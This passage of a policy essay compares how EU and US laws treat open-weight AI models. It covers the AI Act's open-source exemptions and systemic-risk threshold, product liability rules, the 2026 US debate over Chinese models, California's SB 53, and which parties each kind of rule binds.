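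The duty to share repairs is harder to meet with a model, however, because developers can seldom merge an outsider's changes to the weights. The Act clearly covers an app that contains the weights, but it defines software in terms of computer code, so it is unclear whether a file of weights published by itself is covered.

The role of steward also fits few of the leading open-weight models. Foundations support Linux and many libraries, but most leading models come from companies that sell hosting or other services. Those companies look more like manufacturers, even when they give the weights away.

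### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

The EU has also changed its compensation rules through the revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive explicitly defines software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost private data.

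The directive exempts open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. The exemption does not cover a company that builds the software into a commercial product. Suppose a nonprofit publishes a language model, and a company puts it into a device that gives patients medical advice. If dangerous advice from the device injures a patient, the company may have to pay compensation, but the nonprofit does not. This is sensible because the company chose to use the model for medicine, could test it for that purpose and earns money that it can use to pay. The company also remains responsible for faults caused by a lack of safety updates, if those updates are within its control.

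Many open-weight models may not qualify for the exemption. The directive describes open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared and that others can freely use, modify and redistribute. A model doesn't obviously fit this description if its licence forbids certain uses, or if its developer publishes the weights but keeps the training code private.

Victims of deliberate misuse will probably get much less from the directive. A girl whose classmate made a fake nude of her would have to show that the image model was defective, even though it did what the classmate wanted. She could argue that people are entitled to expect safeguards against such a foreseeable use, but the courts have yet to decide a case like this under the new rules. If the model came from an unpaid hobbyist, she would have no claim under the directive.

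### The AI Act's exemptions

The EU's AI Act has a narrow exemption for AI systems released under free and open-source licences. The exemption does not cover high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, or uses that the Act prohibits. It also does not remove any duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, complains that the Act does not define open-source AI precisely, and that this encourages developers to make models that are only "openish". She also fears that the Act will discourage people from maintaining open-source projects in Europe.

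Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Developers normally have to write technical documentation and give information to companies that build on their models. Developers of open models don't have to do either if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

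The European Commission's 2025 guidelines make the exemption stricter. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it imposes limits based on a company's number of users. The Llama 3.2 licence does not qualify because it has a threshold of 700 million users.

A developer also loses the exemption if its model poses "systemic risk", meaning that the model is capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. For a language model, a common estimate is

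calculations ≈ 6 × weights in use × word fragments in the training data

The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights and trained on about 15.6 trillion fragments, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost four times the threshold. DeepSeek V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each fragment and trained on 14.8 trillion fragments, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Yet V3 was the more capable model on many tests. The default rule can therefore miss an efficient model, although the Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

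Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties address misuse better than an exemption based on whether the developer makes money, because the danger depends on what the model can do. Protecting the weights from theft matters before release but makes little sense once the developer has published them.

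The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, though developers of models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but for an open-weight model such an order could stop only new downloads.

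Most of the EU's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Kazeeva notes that the EU has postponed their deadlines from August 2026 to 2027 and 2028. In the same package, it agreed to ban "nudification" apps. The ban suits fake nudes better than rules about general-purpose models do, because it targets companies that offer a harmful service, whether they use open or closed weights. But when someone makes the pictures at home with downloaded weights, there is no such company to shut down.

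### Should open models get exemptions at all?

Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, argues that open models should meet the same legal and ethical standards as closed ones. He was a lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI, which makes Olmo, until January 2025. He grants that open models are useful to researchers, but argues that releasing a model for free does not make it lawful to copy books without permission or publish private information. Open release can make these problems worse, because nobody can delete the data from every copy of the model. Atkinson also finds little evidence that open models do society more good than closed ones, or that they weaken the largest companies. He would exempt only genuine non-commercial research that meets strict conditions.

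His objection to special treatment under copyright and privacy law is strong, but it counts less against the European exemptions. Even exempt developers need a copyright policy under the AI Act, and the exemption mainly spares them paperwork. The two other European laws go further and excuse people who earn nothing from their work. The reasoning is that a volunteer who could be sued over every product containing his code would probably stop publishing it. The company that sells the product knows how its customers use it and can buy insurance.

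That reasoning works well for faults but poorly for misuse. A free model from a university can help a terrorist as much as one from a company, and the terrorist can get either without going through a downstream seller. Tech Policy Press therefore rejects both a ban on open-weight models and an exemption from rules on reducing risk. It would require every developer to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. A small model that sorts emails should need very little work to meet this requirement. For a model that can break into company networks, an acceptable level may be impossible to reach after release, so the requirement could amount to a ban on publishing the weights.

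### The American debate in 2026

In July 2026 American officials were considering export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. They were worried about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The trade representative, Jamieson Greer, called Chinese distillation of American models a form of theft. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted to hold Chinese models to the same standards as American ones, but the government had no detailed safety standards for American models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. The article reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning officials about powerful open-weight models, while David Sacks, an administration adviser, and others feared that the largest companies would use safety rules to keep out competitors.

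On 24 July, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected in their open letter. *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) notes that the companies wanted the United States to build its own open models in a field that China dominated.

In August the White House showed technology companies a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people who said the framework would cover the best products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic but exempt open-weight models. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covered.

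Exempting open-weight models from testing is hard to justify on safety grounds. They were less capable than the best closed models, but nobody can correct them after release. The exemption makes more sense as industrial policy, since it spares American developers delays that Chinese ones might not face. Even so, open weights were not a declared priority. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, found no mention of them in the White House's 24-page national security technology strategy.

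The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a later bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The bill would leave people free to choose either, but would not make American models harder to misuse.

On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. In it, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares the models to Huawei's network equipment, which spread because it was cheap and worked well, until Congress had to spend 5 billion dollars to remove and replace it. Sharma (2026) had already made this comparison in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, arguing that China gives the weights away to sell the products around them.

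The comparison is only partly convincing. A model is easier to replace than a phone mast, and a company that runs a model on its own computers does not need the developer to keep it working. But the committee is right that a model is harder to trace, because anyone can adapt it, rename it and put it into another product.

According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the report makes 12 recommendations, including an American programme for open-weight models and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. The chairs also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. This is a good idea to borrow from software, where a similar list of components would have helped companies find Log4j in their products. But the AI version relies on each supplier to report where its model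 came from.

Procurement rules can do little about crime, as the committee's most alarming example shows. In late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports the committee cites, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model. Banning Chinese models from the banks' own computers would not have made this attack any harder.

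### State law and federal bills

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no exemption for open weights. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold. The largest Llama 3.1 model was trained with less, so the law would not cover it. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law counts making a model available for others to modify or copy as a release, so it clearly covers published weights.

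A developer can comply with SB 53 and still publish a model's weights, provided it discloses how it assessed the risks. The law does not require developers to be able to shut a model down. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, included that requirement, but many supporters of open models opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 is therefore workable for open models, but it does not stop a developer from publishing a dangerous one after describing the danger honestly.

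A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would go further. It would prohibit developers from releasing a model above the same threshold, including by publishing it as open source, unless they took part in a federal testing programme. Unlike the White House framework, it would require the same testing of open and closed models. Congress has not passed it.

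### Whom each law would bind

| | Developers | Hosts and model hubs | Lawful users | Criminals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on open weights | Domestic ones must stop publishing; foreign ones may continue | Must remove models | Lose access | Can keep old copies and download new ones abroad |
| Compulsory testing before release | Must test, and may have to withhold a model | Could refuse untested models | Wait longer for some models | Cannot download a withheld model, but keep older ones |
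| Procurement rules | May lose government customers | May lose government customers | Affect public bodies and contractors | No effect |
| Liability for defective products | Commercial ones may have to pay for faults | Depends on their role | Companies that sell products may have to pay | Almost no effect |

A ban would mainly affect people who obey the law. Hugging Face would have to take down models, and hospitals and laboratories would have to stop using them, while a blackmailer could keep using a copy on a home computer. If other countries adopted the ban too, criminals' copies would become less useful over time as they fell behind newer models, but old models are already good enough to make fake nudes.

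Procurement rules are much narrower and easier to enforce, because the government can refuse to pay a contractor that breaks them. They make sense where officials fear that a model has a hidden fault or that its developer might stop supporting it. They also avoid most of the free-speech problem, since they concern what the government buys.

Liability works best on companies with money and a reputation to lose. It gives them a reason to test a model before building a product on it, which volunteers cannot do for every possible use. It does not deter someone who intends to commit a crime and hopes to remain anonymous.

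Hosts, the companies that run models for users, deserve more attention than they usually get in bans on downloading. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls on models and argues that companies that provide access are often in the best position to prevent misuse. This argument is persuasive for the largest models, which few people can run themselves. But an attacker can also rent a server and install the weights without telling its owner what the model is for, and people can run small models without a host.

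Criminal law applies directly to offenders, whichever model they use. The American Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It applies to people a developer cannot control, but they can be prosecuted only after they have published an image, and only if the police can identify them.

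Compulsory testing is the only one of these measures that could keep a dangerous new model from criminals without taking existing models away from everyone else. To work, it needs tests that detect the danger, officials who are willing to block a release, and a way to reach foreign developers. The American government cannot stop a company in Beijing from posting a model's weights, but it can make testing a condition of doing business with American customers. That would give a company a reason to comply if it wants to sell hosting or other services in the United States, but not if it only wants to give its weights away.
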